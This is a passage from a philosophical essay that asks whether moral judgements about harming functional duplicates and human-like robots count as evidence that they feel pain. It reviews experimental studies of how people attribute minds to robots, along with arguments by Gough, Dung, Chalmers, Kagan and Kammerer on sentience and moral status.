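In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) repeated the robot study with 429 people, then ran it with a modified story on another 677. In the original story, a Dr Richardson either re-oils the circuits of George, the robot, or stabs his sensors because he envies George's creator. In the modified story, Richardson is the creator and harms George because he is bored with maintaining him. In each experiment, half of the participants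 read that George could detect and show emotions such as happiness and fear, and the other half read that he had no emotional abilities. All participants then rated how strongly they agreed that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Average rating of George's capacity for pain | Harmed | Not harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 |
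| Experiment 1, no emotional abilities | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| Experiment 2, shows emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Experiment 2, no emotional abilities | 1.57 | 1.34 |

Harm raised the ratings in every row, but only a little, and most readers still disagreed that George could feel pain. The effects were well below 0.38 standard deviations, the smallest that Ward and his colleagues had reported. Harm also did not raise the overall amount of mind that readers attributed to George. Readers who gave him more capacity for pain also gave him more mind in general, but harm had a separate negative effect of about the same size, and the two cancelled out. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people may first react to the robot as a victim and then, on reflection, deny it a mind to justify the harm, but their data cannot confirm this.

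The researchers' check on their stories is more revealing for the circularity objection. Readers rated Dr Richardson's conduct from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right). Harming George averaged 2.33 in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second, against about 5.1 for looking after him. So people thought it quite wrong to harm a robot, even though on the whole they did not believe it could feel pain. The description of George's emotional abilities raised his pain ratings more than the harm did, but it made no statistically significant difference to how wrong people found the act, though the averages for harming him leaned in the expected direction.

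These readers do not seem to have derived their moral verdict from a belief about pain, though the circularity objection says people do. But a verdict that hardly changes when people become more willing to attribute pain is also poor evidence of pain. The question was about Richardson's action as a whole, so readers may have been condemning his envy or the damage to a valuable machine. Answers to a question about the harm to George himself might have been more closely related to the pain ratings.

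It is also unclear whether wrongdoing produces the effect. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, showed 253 people a picture of a human or robotic face, with or without a burn, facing either a taser or a flower. People attributed more mind to the burned faces, and the increase was associated with perceived pain and empathy. The other party's intentions, hostile or kind, made no difference to how much mind they saw. These results fit a theory based on empathy at least as well as one in which seeing a wrongdoer leads people to see a victim. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (2017), people who imagined helping a robot also attributed more mind to it.

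None of these robots is a functional duplicate of a person, and the direction of the effect is hard to predict for a duplicate. In their fifth experiment, Ward and his co-authors described Sharon, an ordinary conscious woman whose boss physically abuses her. Readers of this story thought her *less* able to feel pain than readers of a version without abuse did. Küster and Swiderska point out that the scale may have contributed to the contrast, since ratings of a corpse start near the bottom and ratings of a conscious woman start near the top. If the contrast is genuine, the effect could go either way for the China-body, which pleads like Sharon but has even stranger insides than George. A story about torturing it might make readers wrongly attribute pain to it or overlook pain it feels.

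### Gough's moral option

The experiments concern how people come to attribute minds. Gough's "moral option" is a theory of consciousness itself, which he thinks depends partly on moral status. If he is right, moral thinking about a duplicate bears directly on what it feels.

Gough distinguishes two ways in which moral facts could help determine what is conscious, and leaves both open. In the terms he borrows from Brian Epstein, a teapot's shape and resistance to heat *ground* its being a teapot, because they qualify it as one. Facts about how people make and drink tea *anchor* the category, because they explain why it has those requirements. Moral status might similarly ground consciousness, so that a system's own moral status is part of what makes it conscious. Or moral facts might only anchor consciousness, by fixing the non-moral criteria that a system has to meet.

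Gough's main argument comes from the dispute over fish pain. Researchers on both sides compare fish with humans, but nobody requires fish to be like us in every way, so they have to choose which similarities count. Lynne Sneddon and colleagues say that their criteria reflect the function of pain, which is to avoid damage. Gough argues that their practice does not fit this explanation. They ask whether an injured fish will give something up to get a painkiller, but a painkiller does not help the fish avoid damage and may make damage more likely. They do not ask whether a fish can reflect on which actions are likely to hurt, although that ability would help it avoid damage. Gough concludes that researchers are implicitly looking for features that would make the fish's state matter morally, such as its being bad for the fish apart from any injury.

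A more ordinary explanation also seems to fit researchers' use of the painkiller test. An animal would give something up to end a state that feels bad, so a researcher with no interest in morality would have reason to use the test too. And even if moral concerns guide researchers' choice of criteria, this may only show how they apply the word "conscious". Gough still has to get from how we attribute consciousness to what consciousness is. He admits that the phenomenal stance supports his view only weakly, partly because he is not sure that such inferences are compelling.

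Philosophical zombies present a difficulty because the only reason to deny a zombie moral status seems to be that it is not conscious. The moral judgement would then depend on a prior judgement about consciousness. Gough replies that the stipulation "it is not conscious" works as an instruction not to empathise. He thinks we can conceive of zombies because we can follow that instruction, but he doubts that they are possible. The same diagnosis might apply to the China-body, since a reader who is thinking about radios is not imagining the body's point of view. This would not prove that the body feels pain, because Gough allows that a system may have states that control its behaviour just as ours do and still lack some further feature that consciousness requires.

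Another difficulty is the "passive perceiver", a conscious being with rich perceptual experience but no interests, goals, or pleasant or unpleasant feelings. It seems to have no claims on us. Gough answers that it still has a kind of moral status, because any unpleasant experience it came to have would matter. This makes his theory harder to use as a test, because to know whether the China-body has moral status in this sense, we would apparently need to know whether it would feel its states.

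Peter Carruthers would separate consciousness from moral status. He holds that consciousness requires representations of one's own mental states, which he thinks few animals have, while simpler desires and suffering are enough for a creature to matter morally. He also thinks that we can sympathise with a creature without imagining ourselves in its place. Gough responds with the example of a digital thermometer that records its own readings. It represents its own representations but is surely not conscious, so something about the system as a whole must be missing. Gough thinks that moral considerations help to determine what that is.

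Most philosophers who connect consciousness with moral status say that pain matters because of how it feels. Gough explains the connection the other way round, but he thinks he can accept much of this view. Two facts might each help to explain the other, and moral facts could fix the criteria for consciousness while an individual's experiences explain why that individual matters. If so, a moral judgement about burning a particular duplicate bears on what the criteria should be, and only indirectly on whether the duplicate is in pain. A separate, non-moral investigation would have to establish whether it meets the criteria.

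### When could a moral reaction still be independent evidence?

In the invented figures above, the harm judgement added nothing because 90% of those who believed the duplicate felt nothing would make that judgement whether or not they were right. Suppose instead that only 60% of them would make it if the duplicate were in pain, while 90% still would if it were not. The judgement would then raise the probability of no pain from 58% to 68%, even after accounting for the belief. This could happen only if people's moral reactions responded to something that their opinions about pain did not reflect.

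A moral judgement about a human patient can be independent evidence of pain. A surgeon who is confident that a paralysed patient is fully anaesthetised might still feel that it is wrong to continue, and then realise that she was reacting to a racing pulse. Her reaction came from real evidence rather than from her belief about the anaesthetic. A functional duplicate would offer no such clue, so a reaction to it could be independent evidence only if it reflected an understanding of how pain relates to organisation that the person has not managed to put into a theory.

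The most promising evidence is therefore the reaction of a convinced functionalist who imagines the China-body's situation as vividly as she would a friend's and still finds that burning it seems minor. As a functionalist, she believes the body is in agony, so she cannot have derived her judgement from that belief. The burning seems minor to her anyway, just as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. But she may still have an old hunch that crowds and machines do not feel, and if that hunch is behind her reaction, the reaction is no better as evidence than the hunch.

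She could try to find out by stipulating that the body feels everything a burned person feels. If the burning still seems minor to her, her reaction was never about pain. If it now seems terrible, her reaction depends on what she thinks the body feels, as the argument from harm requires. But we would also expect this result if the old hunch had produced her original reaction.

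## Does the wrongness of hurting something depend on felt pain?

Even if a moral reaction to the China-body is independent of every prior belief about pain, it is evidence about pain only if the wrongness of hurting something depends on what that thing feels, as the linking premise claims.

The argument from harm relies on the claim that if the duplicate felt pain like ours, hurting it would be about as wrong as hurting a person. This is hard to deny, because the duplicate would then match a person in both feelings and organisation, and only its materials and origin could make burning it less wrong. The pain does have to be unpleasant, however. Leonard Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, accepts that some pains may not seem bad to the people who feel them, such as the pains of masochists and of people with pain asymbolia, who feel pain but are not troubled by it.

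Anyone who treats the harm judgement as evidence of pain must also assume that hurting the duplicate would be much less wrong if it felt nothing. Most of the philosophical dispute is about this assumption. If hurting an unfeeling duplicate were just as wrong as hurting a person, someone with perfect moral judgement would condemn burning either one equally, so their verdict would not be evidence of whether the duplicate feels pain.

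### Surgery with and without the feeling

Dung argues that consciousness matters morally, partly by comparing cases that differ in what someone feels. Surgery is less bad under anaesthetic, leaving aside any lasting damage. Torturing an animal would not be nearly as bad if the animal felt no pain. It is bad if a locked-in patient is unhappy, but nobody worries that a patient in a coma is unhappy.

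These comparisons do not isolate felt pain. An anaesthetised patient does not want the surgeon to stop, try to get away or remember the operation, so she lacks most of the functional state as well as the feeling. A coma also takes away much of a person's functional organisation. Anaesthetics remove something that matters a great deal, but it could be the feeling, the functional state or both.

An imaginary offer helps separate the value of phenomenal consciousness from the value of thinking. In Uriah Kriegel's version, which Levy describes, God offers you astonishing success in everything you attempt, but you will lose all phenomenal consciousness. Your thinking will otherwise go on as before. Kriegel says he would be indifferent between this and being destroyed and replaced by a duplicate. Levy is unsure whether he shares the intuition, and suspects that it reflects the values of our time.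 Homer's heroes, who wanted glory more than life, might have accepted the offer for their own sakes.

Suppose instead that surgeons have to burn some tissue from your hand and offer to remove your consciousness, and nothing else, for an hour. You would still scream and beg them to stop, but you would feel nothing. Most people would probably accept gladly, which suggests that they think the feeling is most of what makes pain bad for them. A functionalist will reply that nobody could carry out this offer, because anything with your full functional organisation would feel the burn. But even Levy, who thinks philosophers overrate consciousness, says pain seems bad at least in large part because of how it feels.

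### Sentientism and welfare

Sentientism is the view that a being has moral status only if it is sentient. Chalmers distinguishes two versions. *Consciousness sentientism* requires the capacity for phenomenal consciousness of some kind. *Affective sentientism*, which Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer popularized, requires the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and suffering.

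Both versions of sentientism leave open how much felt pain contributes to the wrongness of a particular act. Chalmers mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who cannot feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear or sadness. She has many positive experiences, so she has moral status on both versions. Holding a flame to her hand against her will would be seriously wrong even though she would feel no pain, because it would injure her and override her wishes. It would probably be less wrong than doing the same to someone who would feel pain.

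Andrew Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, defends a related view about welfare, which is how well or badly things are going for someone. He distinguishes *welfare goods*, which make someone better off, from *welfare subjects*, which can have a level of welfare. On his view, being a welfare subject is the same as being conscious or having the capacity to be. He does not take a side on which theory of consciousness is correct.

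One of his arguments is that questions about welfare make sense only for conscious beings. We can ask whether a person has a life worth living, but it is odd to ask this about a houseplant, or to ask whether you are better off than McDonald's. The view explains why people normally think that someone who dies stops being a welfare subject, since death ends the capacity for consciousness. It also explains the moral importance of consciousness better than the claim that welfare merely requires consciousness does. Most or all welfare goods also require atoms, but nobody thinks being made of atoms is morally important in itself.

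Critics may object that plants can flourish or wither without being conscious. Lee answers that corporations, beehives and livers can do well or badly in the same sense, and that it is hard to find a principled reason to count plants as welfare subjects but not these. Another objection concerns Zero, an imaginary creature that can only experience neutral grey. Zero seems to have nothing at stake, but Lee's view implies that it is a welfare subject. He replies that its welfare could be zero, just as a photon has a charge of zero, whereas the number three has no charge at all.

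If Lee is right, burning an unconscious duplicate cannot make it worse off, but it could still be wrong. Lee assumes that every welfare subject has moral status, but he notes that philosophers disagree about whether only welfare subjects do. He also allows that someone could value plants for their own sake, and think it bad to destroy them, without thinking they have welfare.

Lee's view could also explain why the duplicate's desires might not count. He describes a consistent theory, which he does not favour, on which welfare consists in satisfied desires and even thermostats have desires, but only conscious beings benefit when their desires are satisfied. Chalmers similarly speculates that consciousness "enables" the value of knowledge, friendship and satisfied desires. On such views, the other things that normally matter in a life are good for a being only if it is conscious.

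### Vulcans and zombies

Chalmers tests affective sentientism with "philosophical Vulcans", a more extreme version of the unemotional Vulcans in *Star Trek*. They consciously see, think and act, but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They can still have goals, such as advancing science or helping their families. They are not functional duplicates of ordinary people, because they do not eat for enjoyment or show anger.

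Chalmers thinks that killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive would be monstrous, and that killing a Vulcan is roughly as bad as killing a human. He concludes that affective sentientism is false. To support this, he imagines people whose pleasures and pains are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be strange for the small step from faint feelings to none to make a huge moral difference. If they matter much less, real people with a narrow emotional range seem to matter less than others, which he finds monstrous.

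An affective sentientist can reject the verdict. David DeGrazia imagines conscious angels who act rightly but feel nothing when they succeed or fail. He denies that they have moral status, because nothing seems to be at stake for them. Chalmers answers similar objections by arguing that wanting does not require feeling. Neuroscientists distinguish the brain's system for "wanting" from its system for "liking", and people often do everyday things that give them no pleasure.

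He is much less sure about the zombies in his trolley cases. He leans towards thinking that they do not matter, but calls his views on them unsettled. He grants that a zombie may have desires like a Vulcan's. He has the intuition that such desires are enough to give a conscious creature moral status, but he does not have that intuition about a zombie.

Joshua Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, argues that anyone moved by the Vulcan case should also feel some pressure to accept that zombies matter. A Vulcan's experiences do not feel good or bad, so if they give the Vulcan moral status, something else must explain why. One experience of slight brightness seems to have no value, and it is unclear why adding more such experiences would create any. Shepherd thinks the best explanation is that consciousness puts the Vulcan in direct contact with things of value. But a zombie could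 presumably have other kinds of contact with them, such as knowing that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice is noble, and forming plans in light of that knowledge.

Another explanation is that Vulcans matter because they are agents who pursue goals, and zombies seem to be agents too. Luke Roelofs, who thinks that only conscious motivation creates morally significant interests, points out that empathy with a zombie rests on a mistake, because the zombie claims to have feelings it lacks. Shepherd replies by imagining an unconscious Vulcan that makes no such claims and asks us only to respect its plans. He finds no good reason why we would owe empathy to the conscious Vulcan but not to this one.

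A defender of sentientism could deny that zombies know or want anything. Declan Smithies argues that a state counts as rational thought only if it is conscious or suitably related to consciousness. Shepherd doubts this, partly because humans seem to make rational inferences unconsciously.

Shepherd is "very tempted" to say that a zombie's interests matter for its own sake, but he does not say how much, and he allows that a zombie may have no welfare. Its moral claim on us might instead come from its autonomy, as a right against interference. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has also explored whether we might owe respect to autonomous beings that have no welfare. If we do, someone who ignores the China-body's pleas could wrong it without making its life go worse.

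### The robot child

Shelly Kagan describes a case in which this kind of respect seems to matter a great deal. You are a scientist on a planet of robots, which Kagan stipulates are not sentient. You catch a small one, which protests, and prepare to cut it open to see how it works. Its mother begs you to let her child go. Kagan has no doubt that killing the child would be wrong, because he thinks the robots are agents with plans and hopes for their own lives.

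Kriegel thinks that anyone who sees harm here would have to be "seriously confused". He says you would only be rearranging metal plates, and he complains that words such as "desperately" and "angry" make readers imagine feelings that the robots do not have. Levy suspects that dissecting the robot child would wrong it and its mother as much, or almost as much, as the same act would wrong a biological child and its mother. He adds that nobody is entitled to be as confident as Kriegel is.

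Kriegel's complaint is fair, but Kagan's reason would still apply if the story were rewritten without the words Kriegel objects to. We could say that the small robot has projects for the coming years, understands that you are about to end them, and has refused permission. We could also leave out the mother, so that her reaction plays no part. Someone could still think it wrong to go ahead.

The case needs a bigger change to bear on pain. Suppose you hold a flame to the robot's hand for a minute instead of dissecting the robot, then repair the hand perfectly. The robot goes back to its projects and loses nothing it hoped for in the future, so much of Kagan's explanation no longer applies. You still did something to the robot that it badly wanted you to stop, and that may be a serious wrong. But if you did the same to a person, most of us would mention the agony first when explaining why it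 was wrong.

The trolley cases and the Vulcan cases are also about killing. They are good tests of whether something has moral status, but weaker tests of how wrong it is to hurt that thing. Someone could agree with Kagan that killing the robot would be terrible and still think that briefly burning it would be far less wrong than doing the same to a person.

Levy suggests that feeling pain might be enough to make it wrong to inflict pain on him, while his greater cognitive complexity makes it wrong to frustrate his plans. He argues more broadly that philosophers often appeal to phenomenal consciousness to explain things that *access consciousness* could explain. Information is access conscious when it is available throughout a system for reasoning, speech and action, whether or not having it feels like anything. Some philosophers say, for example, that we have dignity because our experiences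 are private. Levy answers that his thoughts about giraffes are just as private, even if there is nothing it is like to have them.

He also argues that phenomenal consciousness cannot explain why humans usually matter more than mice. Mice are almost certainly conscious, and for all we know their experiences are as rich as ours, but our thinking is clearly more complex. This gives functional properties a large role in moral status. But a sentientist can accept that complexity affects how much a conscious being matters and still hold that complexity gives a being no moral status unless it is conscious.

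### Aliens with something as good as pain

Geoffrey Lee (2012), in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, argues that if consciousness is a physical or functional property of the brain, as reductive materialists believe, the line between conscious and unconscious beings may be less important than it seems. Suppose human consciousness involves nerve cells firing in synchrony about 40 times a second, which brings together information from different parts of the brain. Some intelligent aliens also bring information together, but without anything like nerve cells. If the word "conscious" applies only to the process in us, the aliens are not conscious, but they could still have states that play the same role in their mental lives and are just as significant. Lee calls such beings "quasi-conscious", and their counterpart of pain would be quasi-pain.

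Lee's main argument is that if consciousness is a complex physical property, we are not best placed to judge its importance, because introspection does not reveal what that property is. An unconscious scientist with a complete theory of both humans and the aliens would understand it better than we do. Lee doubts that this scientist would find anything special in humans that the aliens lacked.

Lee mainly asks whether consciousness marks a deep division in nature, and he leaves its moral importance for other work. But he observes that we ordinarily think a zombie's quasi-pain is less bad than real pain because it is so unlike real pain. If the two turned out to be very similar, that reason for caring less about quasi-pain would be much weaker.

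Cutter's argument is most awkward for materialists who reject functionalism. They may say that the China-body feels nothing because it lacks some particular kind of brain activity, but they would have to explain why the difference between nerve cells and radios matters so much morally. Dualists, who believe that consciousness is something beyond the physical, do not have this problem, and Cutter treats the moral significance of consciousness as support for such views.

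### Kammerer and Dung on whether consciousness matters

In *Ethics without sentience*, François Kammerer goes further and argues that phenomenal consciousness probably has no special moral importance. He assumes that the mind consists entirely of ordinary material processes. Since our experiences do not seem to be material processes, he thinks introspection must mislead us about them. Phenomenal consciousness may not exist, in which case it cannot make anything matter. Kammerer also gives two arguments against its special importance if it does exist but is not what it seems.

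Like the illusionist's case of the "tortured" robot, the *argument from indeterminacy* starts from the worry that there would often be no fact about whether something is conscious. For example, if consciousness in humans is the broadcasting of information throughout the brain, there might be no fact about whether the word "conscious" refers to that function or to the nerve cells that carry it out. Kammerer adds that a being's moral status cannot depend on an arbitrary decision about how to use a word.

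The *argument from justification* concerns our reasons for thinking that felt pain is bad. Its badness seems obvious when we introspect, but Kammerer argues that if introspection is wrong about what pain is, we should also trust it less about pain's value. Other moral impressions have seemed secure and turned out to be mistaken. For example, he says that most ancient Greeks seem to have thought slavery was not bad in itself.

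Kammerer suggests that an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop, often intensely, and does not get what it wants. So he does not conclude that we may hurt animals as we please. He thinks desires avoid both problems because we can define them by what they do. On this account, a functional duplicate's pain would be as bad as ours.

Dung defends a modest form of sentientism, on which consciousness itself contributes to moral status or value in at least some cases. He argues that physicalists have to accept only limited indeterminacy, which does not prevent consciousness from contributing in this way. According to Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, Dung proposes that our concept of consciousness may include various truths about what consciousness does, along with the idea that a being usually either has it or lacks it. The concept would then refer to whichever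 natural property fits best. Dung also argues that physicalism gives us no reason to think introspection is unreliable about whether consciousness matters.

In his reply, Kammerer admits that he had overlooked some versions of physicalism of the kind Dung describes, but he still thinks widespread indeterminacy is probable. He also objects that Dung defends a weaker view than the one Kammerer attacked. He draws an analogy with sexists, who are wrong to think that men have special rights that women lack, even though men do have rights. Similarly, felt pain might matter without mattering more than its closest unfelt counterpart. Kammerer calls the stronger view, that consciousness makes a special difference, "distinctive sentientism". He says people usually have this view in mind, because only it has clear implications for two beings that are almost identical except that one is sentient.

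Dung makes a good case that we can be wrong about what pain is and still be right that it is bad. Someone who believes that heat is an invisible fluid can still tell that a stove is too hot to touch. But introspection does not show that an unfelt counterpart of pain would be less bad, because when you attend to a burn, you cannot separate the feeling from the desperate wish for it to stop. Introspection is therefore better evidence that causing pain like ours is enough to make an act wrong than it is evidence that an unfeeling duplicate would matter less. To support the claim about the duplicate, we have to rely on imaginary cases, such as the offer to burn your hand without the feeling.

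### Other reasons not to burn the duplicate

An act can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to what its victim feels, and some of these reasons don't concern the victim at all. A forest, for example, may matter only because of what it does for people and animals. Smithies suspects that we care about Vulcans for this kind of reason, but Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan would be just as bad if it affected nobody else. We can apply the same test to the China-body by changing the story so that harming it affects nobody else.

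| Reason against burning the body | Change to the story that removes it |
|---|---|
| The body is valuable and belongs to someone | Nobody owns it, and the hand heals completely |
| The sight and sound would distress onlookers | Nobody else sees it or finds out |
| Burning a screaming body could make someone crueller to people | The person forgets the whole episode at once |
| The body wants the burning to stop | None, if it is to remain a functional duplicate |

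The first three reasons could explain why a reader condemns the burning without believing the body feels anything. They may also have influenced the readers who condemned the stabbing of the robot George. A reader who still finds the burning terrible after all three changes probably cares about the body itself.

Unlike the other reasons, the fourth is one we cannot remove. If desires are functional states, a duplicate of someone who wants the pain to stop has the same desire. A duplicate without that desire would not be in functional pain, so the case would no longer test functionalism about pain.

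### If functional states matter

On the invented scale used earlier, burning a person's hand has a wrongness of 100, with 60 coming from the pain and 40 from things like insult and damage. The 60 may come partly from the way the pain feels and partly from the thwarted desire for it to stop. The table shows how wrong it would be to burn a duplicate that feels nothing, if everything except the feeling counts as much as it does for a person.

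| Points from the feeling | Points from the thwarted desire | Wrongness of burning an unfeeling duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 |
| 0 | 60 | 100 |

Suppose someone judges the burning gravely wrong, at 70. If all 60 points come from the feeling, 70 is too high for an unfeeling duplicate, so that rating supports the conclusion that the body feels pain. If the points divide equally, 70 is the correct rating for a duplicate that feels nothing. In the last row, even a rating of 100 would not be evidence of felt pain. The mirror argument therefore fails if functional states matter morally.

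Suppose someone judges the burning only slightly wrong, rating it 20. In the second row, taking away the feeling lowers the wrongness only to 70, so the lack of felt pain cannot explain the judgement by itself. The thwarted desire alone should contribute 30, more than the whole rating. So either the body does not want the burning to stop, or its desires do not matter, or the judgement is mistaken. If the body has no such desire, functionalism is wrong about desire as well as pain. In the last row, the lack of felt pain explains none of the drop.

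Someone who accepts the rating of 20 could instead hold that desires, insults and injuries matter for a being's own sake only when it is conscious. An unconscious duplicate would then lose 80 of the 100 points, and the remaining 20 could come from the effects on owners, onlookers and the tormentor. On this view, the rating would fit a body with no experiences of any kind, but not one that saw the flame, understood what was happening and wanted it to stop, yet felt no pain.

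## What do people say when asked about duplicates and human-like robots?

The argument from harm is stronger if other people share a philosopher's reaction that burning the China-body is only slightly wrong. Surveys offer some evidence on whether they do, but most concern behavioural duplicates at best. Researchers also tend to ask about pain or comfort rather than wrongness, and participants do not always accept what they are asked to imagine.

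### Would it feel pain?

In two experiments published in 2010, the philosopher Bryce Huebner had each participant read about one of four individuals: an ordinary human, a human with a computer processor in place of a brain, a robot with a human brain, or a robot with a processor. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, whether the individual had a simple belief, such as that 2 + 2 = 4, and whether it felt pain.

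The ratings for belief did not differ significantly between the four characters. For pain, the ordinary human scored significantly higher than each of the others. Still, of the 25 people who read about the human with a processor, 11 agreed that he felt pain, 8 disagreed and 6 did neither. Of the 23 who read about the robot with a human brain, 9 agreed, 7 disagreed and 7 did neither.

Huebner's other experiment was about emotion instead of pain. This time the ordinary human scored significantly higher than the two individuals with processors, but not significantly higher than the robot with a human brain. Scientific American describes an experiment of the same design in which people were willing to say that a robot believes triangles have three sides, but not that it feels happy when it gets what it wants. They were also more willing to attribute feelings to a creature that looked human, whether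 it had a brain or a processor.

Huebner concludes from his results that common sense is roughly functionalist about belief but not about feeling. But the groups were small, and replacing a brain with a processor doesn't necessarily preserve the brain's functional organisation. Someone who imagines the processor running a much simpler program can doubt that it feels pain and still be a functionalist.

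McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, made the match in behaviour explicit. Their participants read about a Japanese company that makes robot babies out of silicon and steel so that teenagers can practise caring for a newborn. An attentive parent could spend a whole day with one without realising it was a robot. In the story, a bee stings Jane, a normal two-week-old baby, and Jane-R, a robot that looks like her identical twin. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that Jane-R feels a sensation of pain, then did the same for Jane. They also answered questions about itches, warmth and pressure, and about koalas, praying mantises, Venus flytraps and their robot twins.

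McLaughlin and Rose analysed answers from 81 people in one experiment and 170 in another. People attributed far less feeling to the robots than to their living twins. They were also more willing to attribute feelings to a Venus flytrap than to a robot baby. Participants who correctly answered a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers were, on the whole, less willing to attribute feelings to the robots, which suggests that this reluctance is not a snap reaction. About three quarters of participants in each experiment thought the story was at least possible.

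But Jane-R is only a behavioural duplicate of Jane, and McLaughlin and Rose stress in their story that the two are very different inside, so a functionalist can agree that Jane-R feels nothing. They left out functional duplicates because they thought the idea would be hard to explain to people with no background in philosophy of mind or cognitive psychology. Their story also gives readers a reason to distrust the robot's cries, because the company designed Jane-R to pass for a baby and even gave it a mechanism that turns milk into imitation faeces. Block discounted the screams of his little-men robots on similar grounds. Everyone also rated the robot and the baby side by side, which may have encouraged them to look for a contrast.

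### An android copy of you

*Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will* (Sytsma and Snater, 2021) used a case much closer to a functional duplicate. According to the supplemental materials, 482 people imagined that scientists scan their body and brain at the molecular level, then build an android that looks exactly like them and is run by a perfect computer simulation of their working brain. Another 404 people imagined that the scientists use the scan to build a physical duplicate, molecule by molecule, but cannot copy any non-physical soul or mind. The participants came from more than 100 countries and had answered an ad for a free personality test. They rated 25 statements about the duplicate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly).

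| The duplicate would... | Android | Physical duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| feel pain when injured | 4.25 | 4.88 |
| deserve human rights | 4.46 | 5.07 |
| be alive | 4.47 | 4.96 |
| have emotions | 4.40 | 4.79 |
| be conscious | 4.70 | 4.79 |
| understand English | 5.81 | 5.46 |

Only the differences for pain, rights and being alive were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On average, people leaned slightly towards agreeing that the android would feel pain, whereas the argument from harm might lead one to expect them to deny it confidently.

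The android's scores for pain and rights are both lower, by about 0.6 points each. We would expect this if people thought that rights depend partly on felt pain. But the averages do not show whether the same people lowered both ratings, and someone who did may have started from a belief about pain, which is the circularity objection.

Silicon seems to explain only part of the doubt about the android, since even the flesh-and-blood copy scored more than two points below full agreement for pain. The remark about souls may have lowered that score, and nobody rated an ordinary person for comparison. Still, some participants may doubt that copies of any kind feel pain.

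The two duplicates scored almost the same for consciousness, which is odd if "conscious" means having experiences such as pain. Sytsma and Snater argue that most people use the word to mean being awake, aware and in control. A participant who uses it that way could call the android conscious and deny that it feels anything without contradicting themselves.

The researchers did not ask whether participants accepted the scenario, but the scores for understanding English suggest that many did not work out what it implied. Everyone was reading the questions in English, so an exact copy of any of them should understand it, yet the physical duplicate averaged only 5.46. Many participants also read carelessly, as only 41% of those who completed a strict attention check passed it. Among those who passed, the gap in pain scores between the android (4.32) and the physical duplicate (5.28) was wider.

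The android is a functional duplicate if the simulation reproduces how each part of the brain affects the others, but a reader might instead picture a program that only predicts what the person would do. The word "simulation" can also suggest pretence. And someone could think it wrong to hurt the android without thinking it deserves human rights, since those could include the right to vote or to own property.

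### Comfort with robots that seem human

People may have doubts about an android because they think it would fall short of a person. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out this explanation by describing robots that match humans completely. They propose that people still deny such robots human qualities, partly because the robots are not biological and partly because denying them suits people. They define "anti-robot speciesism" as treating a robot differently because it does not belong to the human species, even if it has the same abilities and appearance as a human.

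In initial interviews, most people preferred humans to robots that would be indistinguishable from humans in every way, and many eventually gave biology as the reason. They thought living things have something robots lack, such as consciousness, a soul or the capacity for empathy.

In most of the later experiments, participants saw a photograph of a person. Some were told that it showed a human, and others that it showed an advanced robot. Some experiments also included a photograph of a real robot that looked less human. All ratings below run from 0 to 10, and higher scores are more favourable.

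| Experiment | What people rated | Real robot | "Robot" in a photo of a human | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (204 people) | Comfort interacting with it | 4.30 | 5.67 | 7.01 |
| 2 (301 people) | Comfort shopping at a pharmacy where it works | 3.92 | 5.35 | 9.11 |
| 2 | Consciousness and a soul | 0.90 | 1.68 | 8.60 |
| 3 (201 people) | Its service in a health shop | not tested | 5.27 | 6.83 |
| 3 | Consciousness, a soul, empathy and experience of meaning | not tested | 1.72 | 7.01 |
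| 5 (610 people) | Its service in a shop | not tested | 5.67 | 6.44 |

The scores for consciousness and a soul are strikingly low. In the third experiment, people read that the robots would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". If they had fully believed this, they should have rated the robot's mind about as highly as the human's. But the rest of the description mentions only how the robots look, move, talk and work. A participant could accept that the robot is a behavioural duplicate and still wonder whether it is conscious. So the low scores may reflect reasonable doubt as well as prejudice.

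In the fourth experiment, De Freitas and colleagues tried to change people's minds about robot consciousness by showing 200 people a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. They then asked them to write about why the arguments were likely to be true. Belief that robots could eventually have conscious minds averaged 6.36 among those who saw the case for it and 3.02 among those who saw the case against. The first group was also more comfortable with the idea of a robot in a shop (5.11 against 3.88), more interested in having one as a companion (3.50 against 1.87), and felt more strongly that the robot blurred the line between humans and machines.

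So a belief about a robot's mind can influence how people feel about the robot. If moral judgements work the same way, this supports the circularity objection. But participants had just written in favour of one side, so they may have felt some pressure to answer consistently.

In the fifth experiment, people who had taken a shop assistant for human did not keep their good opinion of her after learning that she was a robot. They rated her service 5.53, about the same as participants who had known all along. Two days earlier, all participants had rated general claims, such as that robots will always count for less than humans morally. Among the 65% who scored above 4.4 out of 10 on this measure, the human received clearly better ratings than the robot that people knew about from the start. Among the rest, there was no significant difference, so the preference for humans is far from universal,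 at least in a shop.

None of these questions is about harm, and comfort is a poor substitute, since people can be uneasy around a machine because they think it feels. Gray and Wegner propose in *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012) that machines become unnerving when people think they can feel and sense. De Freitas and colleagues took the questions for their first experiment from that work, so a low comfort score there does not show that participants thought the robot felt nothing. In their fourth experiment, however, belief in robot minds made people more comfortable.

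### Robots in radioactive mines

The sixth experiment does ask about wrongness. De Freitas and colleagues expected people to play down a robot's mind when humans benefit from using the robot up. They drew on research about eating meat, including a study in which people rated kangaroos as less capable of suffering when the kangaroos were labelled as food animals. People who want to eat an animal are uncomfortable thinking that it can suffer, and denying that it can removes the discomfort.

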